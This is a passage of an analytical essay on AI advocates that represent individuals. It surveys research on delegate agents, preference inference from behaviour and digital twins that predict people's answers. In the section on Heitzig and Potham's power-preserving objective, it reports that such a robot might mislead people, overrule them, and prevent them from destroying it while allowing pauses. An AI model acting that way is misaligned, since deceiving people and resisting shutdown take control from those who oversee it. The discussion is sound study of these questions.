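For someone designing an advocate, the most useful part of the argument is Krier's remark that people reveal tacit knowledge only through their actions and choices. If that is true, an advocate that takes over Maya's choices loses its best source of evidence about her. It would never see her walk into the wrong flat and turn round. Hayek's argument is therefore a good reason to let Maya keep choosing, so that the AI can keep learning about her, but it gives little reason to think that an AI could never know her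 well.

### What happened when agents spoke for people

A public website called Habermolt has tried out this division of work on a small scale. Its users' AI agents take part in group discussions for them, on questions such as whether to ban social media for people under 15. Low, Duys and colleagues (2026), in *Habermolt*, describe how it works:

1. The agent interviews its user and writes what it learns into a memory, a plain text document that the user can read and edit.
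2. On a schedule the user sets, the agent looks for open discussions and joins those where it judges that it knows enough to represent the user.
3. It writes an opinion for the user and ranks the statements that other agents propose as a shared position. A voting rule then selects the winner.
4. The user can change or withdraw anything the agent has said, and the site recalculates the result. A weekly email shows the user the action that most risks misrepresenting them.

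The design makes each agent a delegate, a representative that follows the user's expressed wishes. Its success depends on the agent expressing the user's view and on the user correcting the agent when it doesn't, both of which turned out to be difficult.

In the discussion about social media, the result could depend on which questions the agent asks. Low and Duys, in *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives*, explain that a parent leans towards a ban if asked how worried they are about children's mental health online, but against it if asked whether the state should decide what teenagers do online. Both questions are fair, and the parent has probably thought about both concerns. The agent also decides what to record and how to interpret a vague answer, so it helps form the view it later represents.

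Agents wrote more similar opinions when they worked from memory alone than when they wrote after an interview on the topic. Low and colleagues measured similarity with a score on which two texts with the same meaning get about 1. The average was 0.745 for 766 opinions written from memory and 0.649 for 33 written after an interview. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same four words, "Technical safety governance is". Longer memories didn't make opinions more distinctive. This suggests that the agents were filling gaps with the language model's own usual views. The comparison is rough, because only 33 opinions followed an interview and people who complete one may have more distinctive views to begin with. Distinctive opinions can also misrepresent the people they are written for.

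Of the 91 people who had submitted an opinion through an agent hosted by the site, only 8 had ever revised one. Some of the rest may have been satisfied, but probably not all of them were. The site had about 15 opinions for each agent, so if agents had misread their users only one time in ten, the average user would have had one or two opinions to correct. A correction usually changed the agent's memory and therefore its later opinions, but it didn't fix similar mistakes in earlier discussions, so users had more to correct the more their agents had already done.

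Low and Duys first treated revision as an afterthought but came to think it mattered most. They suspect that people don't check their agents when the outcome changes nothing for them. If so, people might check more carefully when an advocate is negotiating their salary. But an advocate is useful largely because it saves a person attention, and it saves very little if the person has to review each of its judgements. If the person never reviews them, an agent that started as a delegate ends up relying on its own judgement or on the tendencies of the model it runs on.

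### A life that the person leads

Another reason to leave people as the judges of their own good would apply even to an advocate that never made a mistake. Cosmos Institute's *The Division of Judgment* describes a parent who asks an AI agent what to teach her child. She loses little if she takes its answer once, but if she does so every day, she may no longer have a view of her own. That would be a loss even if the agent's answers were better than hers, because a good life has to be one that the person leads. *guardian angel*, an essay on gwern.net, describes a similar division of work, in which a personal AI learns to emulate its user's values and output while the user concentrates on deciding what is worth doing.

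This is a good argument against an advocate that runs somebody's life, but it doesn't show that extrapolation is a mistake. If leading one's own life is part of a person's good, a competent extrapolation would include it. Maya's informed selves might all say that she should decide about her career herself, even if she decides badly. The argument is more about what an advocate should do with its conclusions than about whether it can reach them. It is also limited by the fact that some people are happy to hand over some decisions. A parent who lets an agent plan the week's meals so that she has time to teach her child to read is still leading her own life.

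### Standards for a good assistant

An advocate could also aim to meet the standards that suit its role, as people expect of an accountant or a nurse, instead of aiming at the person's momentary or extrapolated preferences. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) propose this for AI systems in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*. They regard informed preferences as a partial solution, which works when people change their minds only because they learn something. This solution does not cover cases where the values themselves change, as Maya's would if she had a child.

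For a general-purpose assistant, they suggest four standards:

- It doesn't presume to be certain about what the person prefers or values, and it is wary of carrying a preference over from one setting to another.
- It recognises that some choices are hard and some options may not be comparable. It helps the person to make an informed choice without claiming to know which option is best.
- It respects the person's values, which can take priority over an immediate request, and lets those values develop without manipulating them.
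- It respects other people, and might refuse a request to harm them.

Developers already train assistants partly in this way. The people who rate an AI's answers during training usually judge whether an answer follows the instructions or avoids harm. These opinions about what a good assistant does may have little to do with what the rater personally wants.

The main advantage of such standards is that people can check them. A reviewer can read the advice given to Maya and see whether the advocate mentioned the alternatives, stated the limits of its knowledge and left the decision to her. No reviewer can check whether her informed self would take the partnership. Lawyers work under similar rules, and they can advise clients well without a theory of what makes a client's life go best.

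The third standard brings back some of the old difficulty. If a person's values can take priority over a request, the assistant has to decide when the two conflict, which requires a short extrapolation. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say that an assistant might dissuade an angry person from acting against their better nature, but to do that it needs some idea of what that better nature is. To let values develop without manipulation, it also has to tell acceptable influences from unacceptable ones, which can be hard, as with the egoist novel. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues leave the details for society to negotiate. This is reasonable for standards that govern millions of assistants, but it means that Maya is not the only judge of how her advocate should treat her.

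### Protecting the power to choose

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, go further and propose an AI that forms no beliefs about what a person actually wants. It tries to keep as many goals as possible within the person's reach. They measure this power with a formula that, in its simplest version, is

power = log₂(p₁² + p₂² + … + pₙ²)

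Each p is the probability that the person would reach one of n possible goals if they pursued it. The result is in bits, so someone who can reach any of eight goals for certain has 3 bits of power. Squaring the probabilities gives more weight to goals the person can reach reliably. A choice between two certain outcomes gives 1² + 1² = 2, or 1 bit. A choice between two coin tosses offers four possible outcomes, each with a probability of one half, which gives 4 × 0.5² = 1, or 0 bits.

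Suppose Maya could certainly stay in law, and would have a 50% chance of becoming a teacher if she tried and a 20% chance of finding work abroad. Her advocate could leave things as they are, help her qualify as a teacher, or sign a contract that ties her to her law firm.

| What the advocate does | Law | Teaching | Abroad | Sum of squares | Power in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 1.29 | 0.37 |
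| Helps her to qualify | 1 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 1.85 | 0.89 |
| Signs the contract | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The advocate would help her qualify without knowing or guessing which career she wants. This avoids the objections about many informed selves and how to extrapolate, because the advocate doesn't rely on what a better-informed version of her would want.

Heitzig and Potham tested a fuller version of the objective in a small grid world, where a locked door stood between a simulated person and the square they wanted to reach. The robot had no information about which square that was, but in all five training runs it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way. The test shows that the objective can produce helpful behaviour in a very simple world, where being able to reach more squares is plainly useful.

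The sequel, *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026), derives a similar formula from a list of conditions that a measure of power should satisfy. It also works out when such a robot would question an order. Suppose a person gives the wrong order 10% of the time, and the value of getting what they want falls by 1% with each step of delay. If the robot obeys at once, the person's discounted chance of getting what they want is about 89%. If it asks for confirmation once, the figure rises to 96%. Asking a second time lowers it slightly because of the delay, so the robot asks once and then obeys. This is a sensible way to deal with slips, but it would not save Fred from the genie, since he would confirm his wish.

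The robot doesn't always leave the person as the judge, either. It would withhold the means of self-harm unless it thought the person very probably wouldn't use them, because an injured or dead person can reach fewer goals. It might mislead people about one another if the truth would leave them less able to get what they want. It would probably let people pause it but prevent them from destroying it. In each case it overrules someone to protect their future power, much as a trustee might to protect their future happiness.

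Having more options is also not always better for a person. Maya might want to marry, take a vow or give away her savings because doing so would close off other lives. The advocate would count this as a loss of power, though it would eventually let her do it. The measure also depends on how the designer divides up the goals. If "work abroad" becomes 50 separate goals, one for each city, and Maya has a 20% chance of reaching any one she chooses, those goals add 2 to the sum, whereas the single goal added 0.04. The advocate would then give far more weight to her prospects abroad, although nothing in her life has changed. Heitzig and Potham recognise that a system could end up with a convenient but inaccurate set of goals.

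They also suggest a middle course, in which the robot starts with no view about a person's goals and gradually gives more weight to those the person seems to have. By changing how fast the robot learns, a designer could choose anything between a robot that only protects options and one that serves particular wishes. This would stop Maya's advocate from giving equal weight to all 50 cities, but the advocate would again rely on a model of what she wants, which could be wrong.

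### The empty box

A defender of extrapolation can reply that a person left to judge can still choose wrongly. Yudkowsky imagines a version of Fred who wants a diamond and chooses box A, which is empty. This Fred refuses to consider that the diamond might be in box B or to discuss what should happen if he is mistaken, yet he would be indignant and bewildered to find box A empty. Yudkowsky calls his volition muddled, and an advocate that leaves the final decision to Fred will give him the empty box.

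That may be the right thing to do for a diamond, since Fred loses only a stone and may listen more carefully next time. But if Ann is about to drink the bleach, nearly everyone would take the glass from her first and explain afterwards. Someone who believes that people should judge for themselves can justify this, because Ann would agree as soon as she heard the explanation. This is Yudkowsky's rule for friends, and it already relies on a short extrapolation. The two sides dispute how far an advocate may go beyond what the person would readily accept, and whether it may do so without permission.

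An advocate that only informs people still has to choose what to tell them. Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2026) describes AI tools meant to help people make decisions they would endorse. One would prepare a briefing on any decision, setting out the best options and their trade-offs. Another would warn people when they might be about to do something they would seriously regret. The user makes the decision in both cases, but the tool needs a model of what the user would endorse on reflection in order to select the best options or predict regret.

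Suppose Maya has an hour to read before she answers the firm's partnership offer. Her advocate has found 400 relevant facts, but she can read only about ten. If it gives her only the facts she asks for, she won't learn about the contract clause she doesn't know exists. If it picks the ten most likely to change her mind, it has to predict how a better-informed Maya would respond. A random selection would avoid taking a view of her interests, but it would be nearly useless to her.

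This part of the reply is correct, but informing someone still takes less accuracy than deciding for them. To choose ten good facts, the advocate only has to know roughly what matters to Maya, and she can ask for the opposing case or show the contract to a friend. If it had misread her and turned the partnership down on her behalf, she would have found out after the firm had made the offer to someone else.

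## Whether behaviour can show which choices are mistakes

Suppose Ben watches television every evening, although he owns running shoes and sometimes says he ought to use them. He may want to run but keep giving in to temptation, or he may prefer television and say what he thinks people expect. An advocate that corrects mistakes has to know which is true. If it gets this wrong, it will either help him keep giving in or push him to run when he is already spending his evenings as he likes.

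Most of the advocate's evidence will be what Ben does. Yudkowsky's procedure, which models how a person decides and then corrects the model's beliefs, has to separate what the person values from the errors they make in pursuing it. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that no procedure can do this from behaviour alone.

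### One habit and three explanations

Their argument uses three objects:

- A policy, π, lists what the person does in every situation.
- A reward function, R, gives every action in every situation a value between −1 and 1.
- A planner, p, turns a reward function into a policy. All of the person's good sense and all of their biases belong to the planner.

A planner p and a reward function R explain the person's behaviour π if p(R) = π. The advocate sees π and has to work out p and R, which is like knowing that two numbers multiply to 12 and having to say what they are.

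Ben has one situation, the evening, and two actions. At least three pairs explain what he does:

| Planner | Value of television | Value of running | Ben's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational: picks the highest value | 1 | 0 | Television |
| Indifferent: picks television whatever the values | 0 | 0 | Television |
| Anti-rational: picks the lowest value | −1 | 0 | Television |

All three pairs predict that Ben will watch television tonight, but they imply different advice. If he is rational, the advocate should leave him alone. If he is indifferent, nothing the advocate does can help or harm him. If he is anti-rational, he dislikes television, and the advocate should get him out of the house.

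The anti-rational pair comes from a general method. Any planner p has a reversed planner −p that flips the sign of every value before planning, so (−p)(R) = p(−R). If the reversed planner is also given reversed values, the two changes cancel out, so (−p)(−R) = p(R) = π. This works for every p and R, so even the correct account of Ben has a reversed version that fits his behaviour equally well.

Any reward function fits, because a planner could ignore it and produce π anyway. An advocate can't avoid the risk of loss by compromising, either. Suppose Ben values one activity at 1 and the other at −1, so that choosing the wrong one leaves him 2 worse off. If the advocate chooses by tossing a coin, Ben gets 0 on average, which is still 1 less than he could have had. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a general theorem that, whatever an advocate does, some reward function makes its loss at least half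 of the largest possible loss.

Nobody seriously thinks that Ben is anti-rational, but we rule that out because of what we already believe about people, and his evenings on the sofa are no evidence against it.

### Why the simplest explanation may be wrong

When several theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. This principle, known as Occam's razor, might seem to eliminate the strange explanations of Ben's behaviour.

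A believable account of Ben is that he values running at 1 and television at 0.6, but his planner adds 0.5 to anything that gives immediate pleasure. Television then scores 1.1, so he chooses it over running. This account has to specify how large the bias is and when it applies. The rational account in the table needs neither detail, because it assigns a value of 1 to whatever Ben does and 0 to everything else.

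Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. A short program can turn any pair that fits Ben into his policy by applying the planner to the reward function. Another short program can turn his policy into any of the three pairs in the table. If the simplest pair that fits Ben took 1,000,000 bits and these two extra programs took 200 bits together, none of the three pairs would need more than 1,000,200. The three pairs are therefore always among the simplest explanations.

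They think the true account is probably much longer, because it has to specify how much of each influence on a person is error. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much those people would pay for goods. The effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine, and a full account of a person's biases would have to include details like this.

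Armstrong and Mindermann offer this step, the weakest in their argument, only as a conjecture. A human brain is complicated anyway, and the true planner and values might be the shortest description of what it does. A similar argument would suggest that simplicity can't help physicists, since they could always replace the laws of nature with a "law" that lists everything that happens.

However, the mirror image would remain a problem even if the conjecture were false. It comes from swapping "highest" for "lowest" and changing the sign of every value, so neither version is clearly simpler. An advocate that chose the wrong one would work against everything Ben cares about.

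A designer could ban the pairs in the table, or require the planner and the values to be about equally complicated. But someone could then combine the banned pairs into an account in which Ben is indifferent on weekdays and rational at weekends. Armstrong and Mindermann see no reason to think the true account would be simpler than such mixtures. They also show that counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't solve the problem.

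### What more evidence can and can't add

Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the advocate already knows Ben's whole policy, so it would learn nothing new from watching him for another thousand evenings. Seeing him in different situations wouldn't separate the rational account from the anti-rational one either. If Ben runs on Saturday mornings, he values running then on the rational account and hates it then on the anti-rational one. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* compares this with two theories of gravity that make identical predictions. No data will change their relative probability, but physicists can safely use either one. An advocate can't safely use either theory of Ben, because the two recommend opposite actions.

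Varied evidence does help with some milder ambiguities. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a trivial way to fit behaviour perfectly, by valuing each action at the logarithm of the probability that the person takes it. But these values mix what an action is worth in itself with what it leads to. Suppose Maya, as a student, nearly always accepted unpaid work at law firms because the firms later hired their trainees. Anyone using this method would conclude that she liked unpaid work, and would wrongly predict that she would keep accepting it if the firms stopped hiring trainees. An experiment that changed people's circumstances could expose this error.

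Preferences are also harder to infer when people are still finding out what they like. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) consider people like a viewer who tries several kinds of film before settling on thrillers. They first assume only that the viewer's choices improve until, on average, they are almost as good as always picking the best option. Under this assumption, an observer can learn which option is best, but has no guarantee of learning how much the viewer values the others. For example, a viewer who has settled on thrillers may never reveal whether documentaries come second or last.

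The observer can learn more if the viewer keeps choosing every kind of film and her choices follow a fixed formula, under which she more often picks the kinds she likes better. In one common version, if she picks thrillers three times as often as comedies, she values thrillers about 1.1 units more, since the natural logarithm of 3 is about 1.1. But this estimate is reliable only if the formula is right. If her husband chooses the film on Fridays and likes comedies, the calculation will overstate how much she likes comedies.

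*From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines when an AI could detect a bias in how someone perceives results. Suppose Ben orders lunch from several cafés and goes back to those that seem good. One café's lunches are good 80% of the time, but Ben is hard to please and recognises only three-quarters of the good ones, so the café seems good to him 60% of the time. An unbiased man whose café really was good 60% of the time would make the same choices with the same probabilities. If Ben perceives every café this way, no method that uses only his orders can tell whether he is biased any better than guessing.

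The proof depends on the AI not seeing the results. An advocate that knew how good the lunches were could do better, but it would need some idea of what makes a lunch good for Ben.

Biechy and colleagues also show that an AI can detect confirmation bias, the habit of discounting evidence against what one already believes, by making an option the user trusts fail many times in a row. An unbiased user gives up on the option, while a sufficiently biased one explains the failures away and keeps choosing it. The AI can't use this test to detect Ben's bias, because he overlooks some good lunches but never mistakes a bad one for a good one, so he would see every arranged failure as a failure, just as an unbiased man would. Whether an AI could detect confirmation bias just by watching, without intervening, is still an open question.

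This result is encouraging because it shows that a well-chosen experiment can succeed where observation alone may fail. But the test works by making things worse for the user, which an advocate would need permission to do. It also tests only for a bias that its designers have already described.

An advocate might instead look inside the person's head, as Yudkowsky imagined an AI doing with Fred's hatred of Steve. Armstrong and Mindermann describe Alice playing poker against Bob. She holds a hand that only one unlikely pair of cards can beat, and she calls his bet. She may want the money and be relying on the odds. Or she may be in love with Bob, want him to win, and infer from his confidence that he has those cards. She calls in both cases, but her reasoning differs. Anyone who could read that reasoning could tell which she wanted, provided they knew which parts of her brain represented the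 odds and which represented Bob's mood.

The problem also arises when a person judges an adviser by its record. In *Choice via AI*, Kops and Tsakas (2026) study an AI that may misread a list of options before recommending what it ranks highest. They show that every recommendation can agree with a person's preferences even though the AI's own ranking is different. After a year of good advice, Maya might know only that her advocate ranks law above teaching, and not where it ranks moving abroad, so the advice would not prove that it had understood her.

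### Assuming particular mistakes

An engineer can avoid the general problem by deciding in advance which mistakes people make. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, assume that people may have false beliefs and may give too much weight to pleasures close at hand. In their model, the value of something falls with delay according to the formula

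present value = value / (1 + k × delay)

where k sets how impatient the person is. With k equal to 1 and the delay in days, $100 now beats $110 tomorrow by 100 to 55. But $110 in 31 days beats $100 in 30 days, by about 3.4 to 3.2. The person plans to wait for the larger sum and changes their mind when the day comes.

They apply this to people walking to lunch. Suppose a woman values a meal at a vegetarian café at 10 and doughnuts at 4. When she sets out, the café is five minutes away. She will pass a doughnut shop after three minutes, and an identical shop is two minutes away in the other direction. With k equal to 1 and the delay in minutes, the café is worth 10/6, or about 1.7, and doughnuts from the nearer shop are worth 4/3, or about 1.3, so she heads for the café. When she reaches the shop on the way, the doughnuts are worth 4 and the café, now two minutes away, is worth 10/3, or about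 3.3, so she goes in. If she had valued the café at 20, it would have been worth about 6.7 at that point and she would have walked past the shop.

An observer who accepts this model, and knows that she had heard of both doughnut shops, can infer what she values from her walk. If she had only wanted doughnuts, she would have gone to the nearer shop. Unless her route was a random slip, she set out for the café and gave in on the way, so she values the café more than the doughnuts, but not by enough to resist them. Someone who foresaw the temptation might take a longer route to avoid the shop, and that detour would also be evidence of what they value.

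Evans and colleagues wrote a program that considers many combinations of values, beliefs, impatience and random error, and gives more weight to those that make the observed route likely. In one test, a simulated person ate doughnuts twice and went to the café once, by the long route. The program gave a 59% probability that this person preferred the café. A version that left out impatience inferred that the person preferred doughnuts and went to the café by random error.

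They then asked people to interpret the same routes:

- In the first experiment, 120 people rated four explanations after seeing earlier trips that suggested a liking for the café. They gave the highest ratings to giving in to temptation or avoiding it.
- In the second, 71 people wrote their own explanations without knowing the walker's tastes or beliefs. For each route, they and the program agreed on the three likeliest kinds of explanation. False beliefs and simple preferences scored above temptation.
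- In the third, 50 people saw the three lunches, and 54% of them thought the person preferred the café.

These results show that the program interprets simple behaviour roughly as people do, but they are weaker evidence that either interpretation is right. The margin of error in the third experiment was 7 percentage points, so the answers are consistent with an even split. Evans and colleagues used human judgement as the standard because they had no better one, and they list finding an alternative as a priority.

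The three lunches also show what can happen when an advocate assumes the wrong bias. Suppose the person loves doughnuts and took the long route to the café only because they had hoped to eat at the noodle shop on the way, which turned out to be closed. An advocate that assumed they had given in to temptation might steer them away from doughnuts for years. If they were instead struggling with temptation and the advocate assumed they weren't, it would keep recommending doughnuts. In either case the advocate could predict their lunches fairly well, so checking its predictions wouldn't reveal the error. Evans and colleagues make a similar point about a smoker who wants to quit. A model can predict the smoker's behaviour well without identifying what the smoker values.

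A longer list of biases would help, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that any list depends on what psychologists have discovered so far. If the AI learns the biases along with the preferences, the original problem returns unless something limits which errors it may consider. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest assuming that people use their limited time and brainpower sensibly, so that many apparent errors become reasonable shortcuts. This seems promising, since it would exclude an anti-rational Ben. Armstrong and Mindermann are more doubtful. They think it would be extremely difficult in practice, and that explaining biases by the conditions in which humans evolved would mean assuming that people want roughly what evolution favoured, which they certainly don't.

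### Whether a settled preference lies underneath

So far the difficulty has been to find out what Ben would want if he made no errors. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, question whether people always have such underlying preferences. They criticise a common practice in economics that they call preference purification. When people choose inconsistently, economists treat some of the choices as mistakes and try to reconstruct what the person would have chosen without those mistakes.

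In one experiment, researchers gave some students a coffee mug and asked how much money they would accept to give it up. Other students chose between a mug and various sums. The typical value was $7.12 in the first group and $3.12 in the second. Being told that you own a mug doesn't seem like a good reason to value it more than twice as much. But we can't tell from the experiment whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

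They then imagine Joe, who picks cake or fruit in a cafeteria depending on which is at the front of the counter. SuperReasoner is exactly like Joe, except that he has Einstein's intelligence, a supercomputer's memory and Gandhi's self-control. He knows everything about how the fruit would affect his health and how much he would enjoy the cake. If these facts don't settle which is better for him, he still feels drawn to whatever is at the front, as Joe does, and he would break no rule of good reasoning by taking it. So removing Joe's errors need not reveal a stable preference between cake and fruit.

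If a truly rational person must always have a consistent ranking, SuperReasoner would have to make one up, and it would be odd to say that Joe had held it all along. Infante and colleagues think that purification tacitly assumes an "inner rational agent", trapped inside a shell of human psychology, who has already decided between the cake and the fruit.

The same doubt applies to the plan for Ben's two flats, where an AI would stop counting losses double and check which flat then scored higher. Infante and colleagues discuss a similar method for a doctor who must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient. Using the patient's inconsistent answers to an earlier survey, the doctor fits a statistical model to estimate how strongly the patient reacts to losses and how they weigh probabilities. The doctor then replaces both figures with those of a perfectly consistent chooser.

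Infante and colleagues ask what error this corrects. Their example is a puzzle from the economist Maurice Allais. Many people prefer a certain $500,000 to a gamble with a 10% chance of $2.5 million, an 89% chance of $500,000 and a 1% chance of nothing, but also prefer a 10% chance of $2.5 million to an 11% chance of $500,000. This combination violates the standard theory of rational choice. Economists can reproduce it in a model by assuming that people misjudge the probabilities, but people who make these choices have just read the probabilities and could repeat them correctly.

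The statistician Leonard Savage, who had helped develop the standard theory, made both of these choices. He then described the gambles differently, decided he had been wrong about the second pair, and reversed that choice. He could have restored consistency just as well by reversing his first choice. Infante and colleagues agree that he reached a view he found acceptable, but see no reason to think it was the only correct one.

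Some inconsistent choices are not mistakes. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) suggests that people sometimes have several competing values and weigh them differently on different occasions. Suppose Maya rates law 8 for pay and 4 for interest, and teaching 3 for pay and 8 for interest. If she weighs pay and interest equally, law scores 6 and teaching 5.5. If pay counts for 40% and interest for 60%, teaching scores 6 and law 5.6. An advocate that treated either result as a mistake would be choosing the weights for her.

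*The Econ within or the Econ above* argues that defenders of purification can answer the charge about the inner agent by relying on structural rationality instead of procedural rationality. Structural rationality is about whether a person's preferences fit together, while procedural rationality is about how the person reasons. This avoids the odd psychology, since Joe's preferences can be consistent without anyone inside him having reasoned their way to them. But always preferring cake and always preferring fruit are both consistent, so the advocate would still need a reason to pick one.

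The critique has limits too, and Infante and colleagues accept that some mistakes are fairly uncontroversial. If several companies sell identical electricity and a household pays more than it needs to because the tariffs are confusing, it has made a mistake. We can rank the options by comparing the bills, without knowing the household's opinions. Ann's glass of bleach is a similar case, since nearly everyone wants to avoid poison and a chemical test can show what is in the glass.

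The philosopher Daniel Hausman defends purified preferences only as evidence of what is good for a person. *On the Econ within* (2016), a reply to Hausman from his critics, acknowledges that he doesn't fully endorse the approach they attack. On his view, an advocate could correct the choice of electricity tariff while having no view on the choice of cake.

Infante and colleagues suggest a more modest aim for cases where an advocate has to act and the person's preferences conflict. The doctor can make the patient's answers consistent because a decision requires it, without claiming to have discovered what the patient really wanted. An advocate could do the same with Ben's preferences about flats if it told him that it had made them consistent itself.

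### What people assume about one another

People seem to recognise one another's mistakes without any of this theory. If a man puts salt in his coffee and grimaces, everyone at the table knows he meant to use sugar. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that their result applies to people as much as to machines, so people must rely on shared assumptions about what others want and what counts as roughly rational. They call these normative assumptions and argue that people can't have learned them from observation alone. They hope that a small set of such assumptions, together with enough data, would let an AI infer the rest.

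An AI may not need anyone to write the assumptions down, because language models learn from text in which people explain, excuse and criticise what others do. They can explain the salt in the coffee as readily as a person can. This is a good reply to the claim that an advocate could never tell a mistake from a wish, since the theorem requires assumptions but doesn't restrict where they come from.

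This doesn't show that the text proves the assumptions. What Ben says is also behaviour, and an anti-rational Ben could say "I ought to run" while hating the idea. If we take his remark as an honest sign of what he wants, we are already making one of the assumptions. A language model learns the same habit of taking remarks as honest from the people who wrote its training text, and that is enough for practical purposes as long as the habit is a good one.

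People also don't fully share these assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. In another study, people disagreed about which answers to Allais's puzzle were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. An advocate that has learned from everybody's writing still has to decide whose idea of a mistake to apply to Maya. It could use hers, but her opinions about her own rationality may change with the order of the questions she is asked.

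The shared assumptions are least reliable for people who want something unusual. Suppose that 100 lawyers turn down a partnership. Ninety of them underrate their own ability and would regret refusing, while the other ten don't want the job. An advocate that has learned that self-doubt usually explains this choice will tell all 100 that they are making a mistake, and it will be right about ninety of them. The other ten will disagree, but so will many of the ninety, so the advocate may treat the ten's disagreement as a sign of self-doubt too.

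## How well AI systems predict an individual's choices and opinions

An advocate would have to know each lawyer well to tell those who underrate themselves from the few who simply don't want a partnership. Researchers have tested how well AI systems know individuals by having the systems predict real people's answers and choices. These tests cover present opinions and momentary preferences, so they are most relevant to the first step of Yudkowsky's procedure, predicting what the person will decide.

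### Agents built from interviews

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, ran an early large test of this kind. An AI interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each about their lives and their views on current issues. The researchers put each person's full transcript into a language model's prompt and told the model to imitate that person. They compared the answers of this "agent" with the person's own. The main test used 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes and circumstances.

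People don't always give the same answer twice, so everyone answered the questions again two weeks later. The researchers then scored each agent by dividing its accuracy by the person's own consistency. On average, people repeated 81% of their answers, the agents matched 69%, and the score was 85%.

This scoring method is fair because nobody should expect an agent to predict an answer that the person would change within two weeks. But an agent that scores 85% usually gets fewer than 85% of the answers right, because the score is its accuracy divided by the person's own consistency. An agent can also match a person's answers more often than the person repeats them. Suppose Ben has a settled opinion on a yes-or-no question but gives the opposite answer one time in ten by accident. His answers on two occasions will agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). An agent that knew his settled opinion would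 match him 90% of the time, for a score of 110% (90 ÷ 82).

The score also looks high partly because so many people give the same answers. In a later version of the study, which used Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, Park and colleagues added a comparison with a rule that picks the most common answer for everyone:

| Basis of the prediction | Answers matched | Share of the person's own consistency |
|---|---|---|
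| Most common answer | 59.3% | 75% |
| Basic demographic facts | 60.4% | 76% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 87% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 92% |
| The person's own answers two weeks apart | 79.5% | 100% |

A rule that uses no information about the person scores 75%. Giving the model an interview with the person closes about half of the gap between that score and the person's own consistency, and giving it both the interview and surveys closes about two-thirds. This improvement reflects real information about individuals, and only some of it came from finding answers that people had already given. People had stated the answer in their interviews for about one question in ten. For about four in ten, the model could infer the answer from the interview, for example that a full-time student probably had no supervisor at work.

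The agents did much worse at predicting what people did in five economic games played for real money, including one in which a player decides how much of a sum to share. On a scale from 0 to 1, their predictions missed people's choices by 0.27 to 0.29 on average. Predicting the average choice for everyone missed by 0.28, and people's own choices two weeks apart differed by 0.21. The interviews gave no advantage. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may bring out the values people express without showing how they act under particular incentives. An advocate that negotiated for someone would need to know both the person's values and how the person acts under those incentives.

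### Digital twins and the average answer

In this research, a digital twin is a language model given a large record of one person and asked to answer as that person would. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, made twins of people who had answered more than 500 questions about their personality, abilities and economic preferences. They then invited the same people to 19 new studies, and 1,784 took part. The studies measured 164 outcomes, such as whether someone would share an article or apply for a job, and the twins answered the same questions.

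Accuracy here is 1 minus the error divided by the scale's range. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the accuracy is 1 − 1/6, or about 0.83. The twins averaged 0.748. Random answers scored 0.629, the same language model with no information about the person scored 0.734, and a version with only 14 demographic facts scored 0.746. The hundreds of other answers therefore raised accuracy by only 0.002 over demographic facts alone.

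They did help the twins tell people apart. The correlation between the twins' answers and the people's was 0.20, which is weak but higher than the demographic version's 0.15. A correlation of 1 would be a perfect match in pattern, and 0 would be no relation. Correlation and accuracy can differ because a twin may get the order right and the level wrong. Suppose two similar people rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4. The demographic version predicts 3 for both, and their twins predict 3 and 5. Every prediction misses by 1, but only the twins' predictions show which person feels less in control.

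In *Item-Mean Surrogates*, Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026) looked for the reason in four public datasets, including this one. They split each answer into the average answer to that question and the person's deviation from it. In all four, predicting the average answer for everyone was more accurate than using the language model's predictions, by 1.1 to 2.9 points out of 100.

Ahn and colleagues measured how much of the variation in the deviations was noise, which no predictor could capture, using a dataset in which people had answered the same questions twice, about four weeks apart. About 61% of the variation was stable. Most of this stable part was specific to the question, as when someone likes jazz more than most people do but dislikes coriander leaf. The model recovered about a tenth of the question-specific part, while people's own earlier answers recovered 58%.

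This is discouraging for the advocate because Maya's steady differences from other people are the main reason for her to have her own advocate, and these models mostly fail to predict them. She would say the same things again next month, so changes in her views don't explain the models' errors.

A more capable model may not fix this. Peng and colleagues tried GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and neither did better overall than the older GPT-4.1. Park and colleagues' interview agents matched 69.4% of answers with Claude Opus 5.5, hardly more than in 2024. The two figures are not exactly comparable, because people's own consistency differs between the two versions. In two datasets, Ahn and colleagues found that training a model on people's answers made it recover less of what was specific to each person, even though its predictions in one dataset became almost as varied as real answers.

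The records contain predictive information that the language model did not use. A standard statistical method, given the same records plus other people's answers to the question, explained 9% of the variation in the deviations in one dataset and 15% in another, while the language model explained 4% and 5%. The statistical method had an advantage because the language model had not seen any answers to the question, but an advocate with many clients could have the same advantage.

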